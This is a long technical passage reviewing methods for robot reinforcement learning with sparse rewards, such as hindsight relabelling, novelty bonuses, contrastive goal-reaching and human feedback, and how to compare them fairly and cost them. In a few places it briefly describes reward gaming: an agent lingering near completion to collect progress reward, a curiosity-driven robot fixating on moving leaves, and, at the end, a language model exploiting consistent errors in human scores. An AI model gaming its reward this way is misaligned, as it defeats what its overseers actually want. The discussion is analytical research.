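Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand to a point 30 centimetres in front of it and 20 centimetres above the table. After 50 steps the hand has stopped 12 centimetres in front and 5 centimetres up, and every reward has been zero. Hindsight relabelling stores this attempt twice, once with the original goal and its zero rewards, and once with the goal changed to the point where the hand ended up, so that the last step earns a reward of 1. The second copy is equally valid because the goal doesn't affect how the arm responds to a command. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action ten steps before arrival now has a value of about 0.90 for reaching that point.

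The policy takes the goal as an input, so the network can apply what it learns about one point to others nearby. As the arm learns to reach more points on purpose, its failed attempts end in more places, which become new practice goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. They taught a simulated arm to push, slide and pick up objects. The reward indicated only whether the object had reached its target, and they found that relabelling was crucial to learning these tasks.

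*RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) used relabelling to coordinate up to eight simulated arms that share a workspace, with up to 40 points to reach among 30 obstacles. An arm has to bring its tool within 2.5 centimetres of a point and within 15 degrees of the right orientation. The reward is sparse. The arms earn a fixed amount for each point they reach and lose some for commands that would cause a collision. After a failed episode, relabelling moves some of the points onto the paths the arms took. Lai and colleagues write, without giving figures, that this did about as well as a well-tuned dense reward, so they used relabelling alone.

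Rewards come close together even though the whole job is long. In a test with 20 points, four arms finished in about 7.5 seconds, or 75 decisions, and each arm handled about five points. A trained arm therefore earned a reward roughly every 15 decisions, slightly less than the length of the pillar task.

Reaching suits this method unusually well, because any place the hand goes could have been a goal. Moving an object is harder. If the hand never touches a block, the block ends where it started, and the relabelled goal is to leave it there, which teaches the agent nothing about pushing. The method also assumes that a program can describe the goal as a state and check whether the agent has reached it. It needs an off-policy algorithm, so the many studies that use PPO as their reward-only baseline can't add it without switching algorithms.

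### The same reach with three rewards

Without relabelling, even a plain reach can defeat a reward-only agent. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm with PPO to reach a 1-centimetre target anywhere within its range. They compared three rewards, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres:

| Reward | What the agent receives | Result |
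|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 at the target, 0 elsewhere | Did not learn |
| Semi-sparse | A bonus at the target, plus a term that rises steadily as the hand gets closer | Learned |
| Dense | $e^{-20d}$ at every step | Learned faster and reached more precisely |

A random policy hits the target in 0.006% of episodes, so the first reward takes about 2 million steps on average. That would be impractical on a physical robot, but this simulator runs about 185,000 steps per second, so the first success should come within about 11 seconds. In 200 million steps, random movement would produce about 100 successes. The agent probably failed because PPO soon discards its rare successes. Weihing and Eivazi did not combine the sparse reward with relabelling, which might have solved the task.

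Despite its name, the dense reward provides little information far from the target. It is 0.82 at 1 centimetre from the target and 0.14 at 10 centimetres, but only about 0.00005 at half a metre. In effect, it surrounds the target with a wide area of gradually decreasing reward, which random movements reach far more often than the target itself.

When Weihing and Eivazi added an obstacle, they compared only the semi-sparse and dense rewards, each with a penalty for bringing any part of the arm too close to the obstacle. The semi-sparse reward led to slightly fewer collisions. The best agents reached the target in 86.8% of episodes with one model of arm and 95.2% with another. These results support the view that the dense reward's formula was at fault in the 2020 brain-signal study, where the arm never got around its obstacle with that reward.

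### Rewards for novelty

An agent can also earn reward for going somewhere new. In the simplest version, the bonus for visiting state $s$ is

$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ counts the visits so far and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. When there are too many states to count, a neural network can replace the counter. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the size of the error serves as the bonus. Curiosity methods reward errors in predicting what happens next.

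Agents with novelty bonuses can handle fairly long horizons. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) reports that a simulated four-legged "ant" reliably reached goals in sparse-reward mazes with 500 to 700 steps per episode. Every method in that comparison received a novelty bonus, so the results don't show how much the bonus contributed.

Rewarding novelty helps little when most new states are useless. Suppose eight cubes lie on a table divided into 100 squares. There are about $100^8 = 10^{16}$ ways to place them, so an agent that takes a billion steps can see at most one in ten million. Nearly every arrangement will be new to it, even though almost none is closer to a tower. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026), neither curiosity nor random network distillation produced a success in a billion steps on an eight-cube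 stacking task.

Novelty bonuses also change what the agent is rewarded for. According to *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are often a form of reward shaping that can lead to worse policies. A count-based bonus fades as states become familiar, but a curiosity bonus may never fade if part of the scene is unpredictable. A robot could then learn to face a window because the leaves outside keep moving.

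An agent that explores from the start of every attempt rarely gets back to the furthest states it has reached. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by keeping an archive of the states the agent has reached, returning it to a promising one and only then exploring. The three-button, 18-place lock, where a mistake sends the dial back to the start, shows the difference this makes when there is no limit on presses. An agent that can restore the furthest place it has reached needs 54 presses on average, or three per place. If it has to repeat the earlier presses after each mistake, it needs about 360. Pressing at random takes about 580 million.

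A simulator can restore a saved state exactly, but a physical robot can't undo some changes, such as a spilled drink. The robot also needs a reliable way to return, such as AutoSERL's arm moving back to a safe point. Someone has to decide which states count as the same, because an archive that counts every small difference as a new state fills up with near-duplicates. After returning to a state, the agent still has no guidance on which direction to explore, which is why the novelty-seeking baseline in the HuGE experiments needed longer than the version with a teacher.

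### Learning which states lead where

Contrastive goal-reaching needs no reward at all. The agent learns to recognise which future states follow from which actions. From a recorded attempt, the program takes a state $s$, an action $a$ and a state $g$ that occurred some steps later. It mixes $g$ with states from other recordings, and a network gives each candidate a score $f$. Training raises the probability of picking out the true future state,

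$$\frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With enough data, the score approaches the logarithm of how much more often $g$ follows this action than it occurs in general. If a goal makes up 2% of all recorded future states but 10% of those that follow a certain action, the action's score is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest scores for its current goal.

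In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) had the agent pursue one difficult goal in every attempt, with no practice on easier goals.

| Task | Attempts by a random policy, all failures | Average attempts before the contrastive agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
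| Get through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

In the arm tasks, the agents learned to move the hand, then push the object and then pick it up, before they had ever succeeded. SAC rarely reached the goal, whether it used a sparse reward, a sparse reward with hindsight relabelling or a dense reward. Contrastive agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people, from easy to hard, also did worse than those given only the hard goal.

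Liu and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why this works. Before the first success, the network's scores for the goal are guesses. The network's design seems to matter, because the method was less effective when a single network computed the score than when the score came from comparing separate descriptions of the action and the goal. When the researchers set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. The method might therefore do poorly in a maze where the direct route leads to a dead end.

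Each attempt in the arm tasks lasts 125 steps, so the first successful peg insertion took about 2 million steps, or 55 hours of continuous movement at ten decisions per second. HIL-SERL, which uses human demonstrations and live corrections, learned to insert a memory card reliably from about 32,000 steps. The tasks and robots differ, but a roughly sixtyfold gap is a strong reason to involve a person when training has to happen on a physical robot.

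### Deeper networks and longer plans

Contrastive agents improve greatly with deeper networks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth from the usual 4 layers to 64, and in some tests to 1,024. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal. It rose two- to fivefold on arm tasks and more than twentyfold in two long ant mazes. In those mazes, the shallow agent must have spent fewer than 50 steps near the goal, so the large multiples partly reflect its low score.

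As layers were added, performance often improved in jumps. Eight layers were enough in one ant maze, while a humanoid robot in a U-shaped maze needed 64. On open ground, a humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself at the target, and one with 16 layers walked to it. With 256 layers, a humanoid in the U-shaped maze learned to vault over the wall. Vaulting reaches the goal, but the owner of a real robot might object to it, and the method has no way to take that feedback. The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods, including two that used hindsight relabelling, on 8 of 10 tasks.

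Park and colleagues' method, C-Slerp, adds a plan of intermediate waypoints. It represents each state as a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, and learns a rotation that matches the typical change over about 100 steps. If the sphere were a circle, with a rotation of 20 degrees and a goal 80 degrees ahead, four rotations would reach the goal, so the agent would place waypoints at 20, 40 and 60 degrees. The agent heads for the furthest waypoint that its current policy seems able to reach, and plans again after a fixed number of steps.

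With no reward and no demonstrations, C-Slerp learned to stack eight cubes, a task where the novelty bonuses had failed. The agent applies force directly to the cubes in this task, so it doesn't have to learn to grasp them. With a gripper, it stacked five cubes, which none of the five other methods ever did. It also did best in the longest mazes, where episodes last up to 2,000 steps. The number of waypoints has to adapt to the distance, because agents with a fixed number made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

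People still supply knowledge when they choose the practice goals. In the main maze experiments, these goals come from all over the free space, so the agent gets easy goals as well as hard ones, but someone has to know where the free space is. Park and colleagues also tested two mazes with only the most distant goal. C-Slerp still had the highest success rate, while SAC with hindsight relabelling never succeeded. All these experiments were simulated and gave the agent exact positions and speeds instead of camera images. Park and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so much practice on real robots would be costly.

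### When practice is limited

In *RoboLongR*, the agents had far less practice. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, allowed 200,000 steps per task, one five-thousandth of the billion steps in the novelty test. They used 18 simulated tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer, putting an item in and closing it. Every agent first learned to imitate 20 demonstrations of its task. Most then practised with PPO and one of several rewards:

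| Training after the demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Sparse reward | 6.8% |
| Learned progress reward (ReWiND, an earlier method) | 22.6% |
| Learned progress reward (RoboLongR) | 31.8% |

Training with the sparse reward slightly lowered success on all 13 tasks where the starting policy ever succeeded, and left the other five at zero. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the training budget can cover as few as 400 attempts. A policy that succeeds 8% of the time would succeed about 30 times in 400 attempts, which is apparently too few for PPO. A method that stored past successes and learned from them repeatedly, as HIL-SERL does with demonstrations, might have done better, but none of the baselines did this.

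The progress reward comes from a network that uses the camera images so far to estimate how much of the task is done, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,760 demonstrations of 88 other tasks and 4,000 recordings from a public collection of robot data. They also shuffled the stages of some demonstrations and set the progress to zero from the first misplaced stage onwards. This trains the network not to score closing an empty drawer as success, even though the final image looks right. Without the shuffled examples, the average success rate fell from 31.8% to 24.3%.

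The agent receives this estimate as its reward at every step and gets no bonus for finishing, so it can earn more reward by staying in a nearly finished state than by completing the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is similar to the one that made robots go in circles when people praised them too much. Their system lowers the network's estimates after three high-scoring failures in a row. Nobody judges the agent's individual actions during practice, but the starting policy and the reward both depend on demonstrations from people or programs that could already do such tasks.

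### Pretrained models as teachers

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns from many recordings of robots at work, so it can guide another agent's training in place of a person. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO with and without this guidance on four simulated arm tasks made ten times as long as usual. The model suggested movements at no more than a fifth of the steps but never controlled the arm, and the agent received a penalty for deviating from the suggestions.

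Within the step budget, PPO alone had a 0% success rate. It reached 8.3% with a teacher that succeeded about 10% of the time, and 40.3% with one that succeeded about 40% of the time. These results are evidence about long horizons more than about sparse rewards. The researchers describe simplifying the rewards only for a second experiment, so PPO probably failed here despite a dense reward.

The second experiment used nine task variants with simplified rewards, and the teacher's advice stopped permanently once the agent began to improve. Average success was 35.3% when the penalty depended on the full difference between the agent's movement and the teacher's, hardly better than the 34.2% for PPO alone, but it rose to 78.1% when the penalty depended only on direction. Under the direction-only rule, an agent that moves 1 centimetre forward when the teacher suggests 4 is not penalized. A person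 giving relative feedback supplies the same kind of information. But results on some tasks varied widely between runs, and Moroncelli and colleagues also note that current models often need expensive extra training for a new environment before their advice is useful.

Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, trained a network on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects to predict where their fingertips would go next. A simulated robot hand then earned extra reward for keeping its own fingertips close to the predictions, on top of a fairly sparse reward for the task. This worked about as well as carefully designed dense rewards, while the sparse reward alone failed. The method needs a robot with a humanlike hand, so it wouldn't transfer to a wheeled robot.

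### Which tasks suit which method

The best choice depends on how easily someone can describe the goal, how much practice the robot can get and what data already exist.

| Feature of the task | Method it favours |
|---|---|
| A program can check the goal, and failed attempts end in places that could have been goals | Hindsight relabelling |
| There are few distinct situations, and exploring them all is affordable | Novelty bonus |
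| The agent can reliably get back to earlier states | Go-Explore |
| Someone can specify the goal state exactly, and millions of simulated steps are cheap | Contrastive goal-reaching |
| The stages have to happen in order, and demonstrations of related tasks exist | Learned progress reward |
| A pretrained model already gives roughly the right directions | Pretrained teacher |
| Practice has to happen on a physical robot within hours | Demonstrations and takeovers |
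| The goal or the acceptable route is easier to recognise than to write down | Human comparisons or relative feedback |

By these criteria, the pillar task of Akinola and colleagues should not need a person in training. The goal is a known place, the robot can practise extensively in simulation, and any spot it reaches could have been the pillar's location. An off-policy agent with hindsight relabelling would be the obvious baseline. The main difficulty would be that the pillar never moves, so the program would have to recalculate the robot's distance and direction readings for each relabelled goal.

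## What a comparison can and cannot establish

Akinola and colleagues found that their guided agents beat agents that ran PPO on the sparse reward. That result would still hold if an agent with hindsight relabelling solved the pillar task without human feedback, but it would no longer be a reason to have a person watch the robot. How much such an experiment establishes depends on which of three claims it is meant to support.

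### Three claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Human input beat this algorithm on this task | Enough runs of both, with the same reward and equal tuning | New runs in which the gap disappears |
| Human input beats every method without a person on this task | A proof, or the failure of strong methods of several kinds | One automatic method that does as well for less |
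| Human feedback is the better training signal in general | Results across many tasks, horizons and people, at equal total cost | Whole classes of tasks where it does worse |

A failed baseline supports only a claim about that algorithm on that task, because small choices can make the same algorithm succeed or fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained PPO to make a simulated robot run. The policy network scored about 2,200 on average with two hidden layers of 64 units, but about −1,200 with layers of 400 and 300 units. They also ran three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

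Changing one training setting can alter how algorithms rank as well as how they score. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven algorithms that try to earn reward while staying within a safety limit. In a block-pushing task, three of them scored between 25 and 34. With a tighter PPO limit on how far each update can change the policy, all three scored about 81 and overtook an algorithm that had been beating them.

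The two Columbia brain-signal studies used the same network and learning settings for every agent, but this doesn't establish that the agents were tuned equally. Akinola and colleagues searched for the best setting for how often the guide policy controls the robot at the start, and Wang and colleagues searched for the best values of two confidence thresholds. Only guided agents have these settings, and neither study describes a comparable search for the sparse-reward agents.

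No experiment can test every method that works without a person, so experiments alone cannot show that human feedback is necessary. For the combination lock in the theory section, a proof shows that no learner without such feedback can do much better than trying sequences until one works. Nobody has such a proof for a real robot task, so a single good automatic method is enough to refute the claim that a person is needed. AutoSERL comes close to doing so for live takeovers. Across Liu and colleagues' six tasks, it needed a total of 154 minutes of training to reach 100% success, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL with an operator. AutoSERL still needed one human demonstration, and its rules needed tuning, since steering the arm back after it strayed 0.5 or 4 centimetres worked less well than the chosen 2 centimetres.

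A general claim about human feedback needs a representative sample of tasks, which the literature doesn't provide. Researchers who want to demonstrate the value of feedback have good reason to pick tasks where the reward-only agent fails. Their studies can show that feedback often helps on such tasks, but not how common those tasks are.

### Putting a price on human help

Studies usually plot success against environment steps, which leaves out the human effort involved. In the 2019 navigation study, seven people gave 55 minutes each and five of them produced a usable guide policy, an average of 77 minutes of participants' time per usable policy. This excludes the time spent fitting 64 electrodes to each person. It also excludes the knowledge in the shortest-path program that supplied the calibration labels and could have steered the robot by itself.

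The number of labels is a poor measure of human effort, because some labels take much more effort than others. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests also measuring the time each request takes and the mental load on the person. The time needed to give demonstrations also varies by task. In *Res-HIL* (2026), 100 demonstrations took 30 minutes for fitting a peg into a hole and 60 minutes for handling a cable.

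*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) charges the agent a fixed cost for each question. A simple extension covers the whole experiment. Let $H$ be the hours people spend and $N$ the number of environment steps. The agent takes $v$ steps per hour, and an hour of robot or computer time costs $m$ times as much as an hour of a person's time. The total cost in human hours is

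$$C = H + \frac{mN}{v}$$

$H$ should include labelling, calibration, supervision, tuning and the work of writing any reward or teacher program. If feedback adds $\Delta H$ hours and saves $\Delta N$ steps, it pays for itself when

$$\Delta N > \frac{v\,\Delta H}{m}$$

*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that training a simulated running robot for 8 million steps took about 3.5 hours on four processor cores, and that the same practice would take a physical robot about 111 hours at 20 decisions per second. A much faster simulator, by Tomilin and colleagues, runs about a million steps per second on one graphics processor in its simpler tasks. The table shows how many steps 55 minutes of feedback would have to save in each case. The prices in the third column are rough assumptions.

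| Where the agent practises | Steps per hour | Price of an hour, in human hours | Steps that feedback must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 3.6 billion | 0.1 | 33 billion |
| Four processor cores | 2.3 million | 0.01 | 210 million |
| Physical robot | 72,000 | 0.5 | 132,000 |

On the four cores, 55 minutes of feedback would have to save 210 million simulated steps to cover its cost. If a reward-only agent can learn the task in 8 million steps, feedback can't save more than that, even if it makes practice unnecessary. On the physical robot, the same feedback needs to save less than two hours of practice to cover its cost. The two break-even points differ by a factor of about 1,600, so the assumed prices would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion.

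Physical practice also takes longer than the steps themselves. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed a session in which a robot arm routed a cable 200 times. The session took about 5.2 hours, but only 104 minutes of that was recorded movement. The rest went on things like placing objects and pausing. If the robot in the table were equally slow, it would take about 24,000 steps per hour, and feedback would only have to save 44,000 steps.

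The formula gives no break-even point if the reward-only agent never learns. The guided agent should then be compared with the least demanding method that does work, such as a dense reward or the one-line rule "walk towards the goal" that worked for Schiavi and colleagues' four-legged robot. Human help can still be the better choice, even in simulation, because an engineer who spends an afternoon getting a dense reward to work has used more human time than a participant who gives 55 minutes of feedback. The formula can also be used to settle trade-offs between two human methods, such as the choice in HuGE between more labels and more steps.

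Published figures often leave $H$ uncertain for robots trained with takeovers. Ankile and colleagues point out that the HIL-SERL paper by Luo and colleagues plots the share of steps under human control over time, but gives no total for any task. The operator watches throughout, so the length of the session is a reasonable estimate of $H$. In their own study, Ankile and colleagues recorded who controlled the arm at every moment. In one version of the cable task, people controlled it for 52% of the training data, or about two hours.

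### How much could be chance?

Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently, because the network starts from random values and the agent explores at random. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines these random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). The p-value probably overstates the significance of the difference, because the test covered the whole curve and neighbouring points on a curve aren't independent. Even so, a study with five runs per method could easily show a difference between two methods that perform equally well.

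The shaded bands on a learning curve are supposed to show this uncertainty, but their width varies between studies. Wang and colleagues shaded one third of a standard deviation on either side of the average over ten runs. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation $\sigma$ divided by the square root of the number of runs:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32\sigma$$

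Their band is therefore about one standard error wide on each side. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for ten runs as 2.262 standard errors, or $0.72\sigma$, so this one-standard-error band is less than half as wide. If the bands of two methods just fail to overlap, the p-value for the difference is about 0.15, which is weak evidence. Akinola and colleagues shaded half a standard deviation, about 70% of the width of a 95% interval.

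Standard deviations and confidence intervals also measure different things, as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, and doesn't shrink with more runs. The confidence interval describes how well we know the average. The standard deviation matters more to someone who plans to train one robot.

Narrow bands matter little when one method nearly always works and the other never does. If all ten guided agents learned a task and none of ten reward-only agents did, the p-value would be about 0.00001. The bands matter for finer comparisons, such as whether 70% accurate feedback is better than 60%, or whether one feedback method beats another. The number of runs needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, is roughly

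$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, applies this kind of calculation to runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Success rates vary far more when agents train on sparse rewards, because some runs find the goal and others never do. In the second brain-signal study by Kim, Shin and Jang, success rates had a standard deviation of about 40 points. Confirming their best result, a rise from 22% to 37%, would take about 110 runs per group.

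Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that it takes 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score across games reliably, while most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, because CURL's published score relied on maximum rather than final performance. When both were scored the same way, DER probably did better.

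Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting interval estimates and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of scores. The interquartile mean is more stable, but Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide failures that matter. In one of their tests, about 5% of agents did extremely badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these agents, and the interquartile mean would drop the few that did appear. Human help on sparse-reward tasks is supposed to prevent failed runs, so the results should include how many runs failed.

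More test attempts can't make up for too few training runs. HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 attempts show that a trained policy is very reliable under the test conditions, but they are little evidence of how often training would produce such a policy. Distinguishing two policies with similar success rates also takes many attempts. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy.

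Researchers can run fewer attempts by stopping once the answer is clear, but only if they use a test designed for early stopping. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns that adding attempts to an ordinary test after seeing the results makes false positives more likely, and proposes a sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier ones. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which establishing a difference took 80 attempts when each was scored as success or failure, but 18 with a graded score.

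### Five people out of seven

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the sample size should be the number of objects, not the number of attempts. Likewise, the sample size for a claim about what a new person's feedback would achieve should be the number of people. Akinola and colleagues trained five agents for each successful participant, so their 25 agents are evidence about only five people.

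A Wilson interval gives a range for an unknown success rate and works reasonably well with small samples. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its ends are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Five successes in seven people give a range of 36% to 92%. Wang and colleagues' four in six give 30% to 90%. Pooling the two gives nine in thirteen, or 42% to 87%, although the tasks and methods differed and the same person may have taken part in both. The method may therefore work for nearly everyone or for fewer than half of people.

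Both studies plot learning curves only for the people whose feedback worked. These curves show how well the method performs when it succeeds, but someone deciding whether to use it needs to know how well it is likely to work with a new person. Suppose agents guided by the five successful people reach an SPL of 0.8 and the other two people's agents stay at 0. The plotted average is 0.8, but the average over all seven people, which is a better estimate for a new volunteer, is only 0.57. The reward-only average includes every failed run, so the plot compares only the successes of one method with all the runs of the other. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues plotted results for all 50 participants as well as for the 15 with the highest cognitive scores.

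Leaving people out can be legitimate if the rule is fixed in advance. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers who study animals often exclude poor performers, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Akinola and colleagues tested each person's decoder for five minutes before the feedback session, so they could have continued only with people whose decoders were more than 60% accurate. The results would then apply to people who pass that test, and the time required would include about half an hour for everyone who fails it.

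### A fairer experiment

A better version of the pillar experiment would keep the sparse reward and add several comparison groups, each ruling out a different explanation for the guided agents' success.

| Comparison group | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Same algorithm, sparse reward only | The agent would have learned without help |
| Hindsight relabelling or a novelty bonus | Better exploration would have been enough |
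| The rule "head for the pillar" | The person added nothing to an obvious hint |
| The same feedback, shuffled at random | Any consistent guide would have helped |
| A guide trained on the calibration labels | Brain signals added nothing to the answers used for calibration |

Shuffling keeps a person's verdicts but randomly assigns them to the wrong actions. A small network trained on shuffled verdicts contains no information about the pillar, but it still tends to pick the same action in similar states. It might therefore carry the robot further than random movement would, and so reach the pillar more often. If it helped as much as a network trained on the original verdicts, the person's judgement wouldn't explain the benefit.

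Every method should get the same tuning effort. Researchers could try, for example, 20 combinations of settings for each method and then test each method's best combination on new random seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same 50 seeds for every version of its method and compares them seed by seed, which can remove some of the noise.

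The experiment should also vary the distance to the goal. The navigation and reaching tasks in the Columbia studies differ in horizon, but also in robot, actions and obstacles, so the effect of length is unclear. Placing the pillar 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps away would isolate that effect. In theory, where mistakes are hard to recover from, the practice a random explorer needs grows exponentially with distance, while the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

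The time limit would have to grow with the distance. Patterson and colleagues show that short limits can make an algorithm look better and more consistent than it is, because a stuck agent starts over sooner. They also recommend giving every agent the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes, since long episodes contain more experience.

Most of the effort would go into collecting human feedback. A study needs about 80 participants to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of people whose feedback works. At 55 minutes each, that comes to 73 hours for one distance and 293 hours for four. Using simulated teachers at every distance and people only at the shortest and longest would halve the human time. It would also show whether simulated teachers predict the results with real people.

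### Beyond the tested tasks

The results of even a fair experiment apply only to the range of situations it covers. Ankile and colleagues trained agents in simulation to fit a nut over a peg. When the peg was fixed and the nut's position varied within a strip of 0.5 by 11.5 centimetres, a learner that started from demonstrations succeeded in 84% of attempts, and HIL-SERL, which adds human takeovers, succeeded in 94%. When the nut could be anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimetres and the peg's position varied too, the success rates were 0% and 2%, so takeovers made almost no difference. The pillar task is closer to the first setup, because its goal never moves and the robot always starts in nearly the same place.

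The experiments also provide little evidence about whether feedback can convey what people want. In most of them, the environment's reward both defines success and serves as the final test, so no agent can outscore one that maximises this reward perfectly, however it learned. Human input can only help the agent reach that maximum sooner, and these experiments measure whether it does. To find out whether feedback conveys goals that the reward misses, researchers would need a different test, such as asking people who didn't train the robot to judge whether it passes too close to bystanders. Schiavi and colleagues' robot learned from a few hundred labels to pass obstacles on a chosen side, which is a small example of feedback conveying such a goal, though a program probably supplied the labels.

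For language-model agents, the closest question is whether to reward each step, such as an edit to a program, or only the outcome, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. In the 2025 paper by Chen, Jia and colleagues, outcome scores are enough under certain conditions but can require exponentially more attempts than step-by-step scores. The robot results would carry over to language models only if three conditions held. First, the model would have to succeed so rarely that outcome rewards gave it almost nothing to learn from. An untrained robot succeeds this rarely, but a pretrained model may already succeed often enough to learn from outcomes alone. Second, people would have to recognise a good step before they knew how the task would end, and their scoring would have to be affordable for attempts that may last hundreds of steps. Third, their errors would have to be mostly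 random, because a model rewarded with their scores could learn to exploit any consistent mistake.
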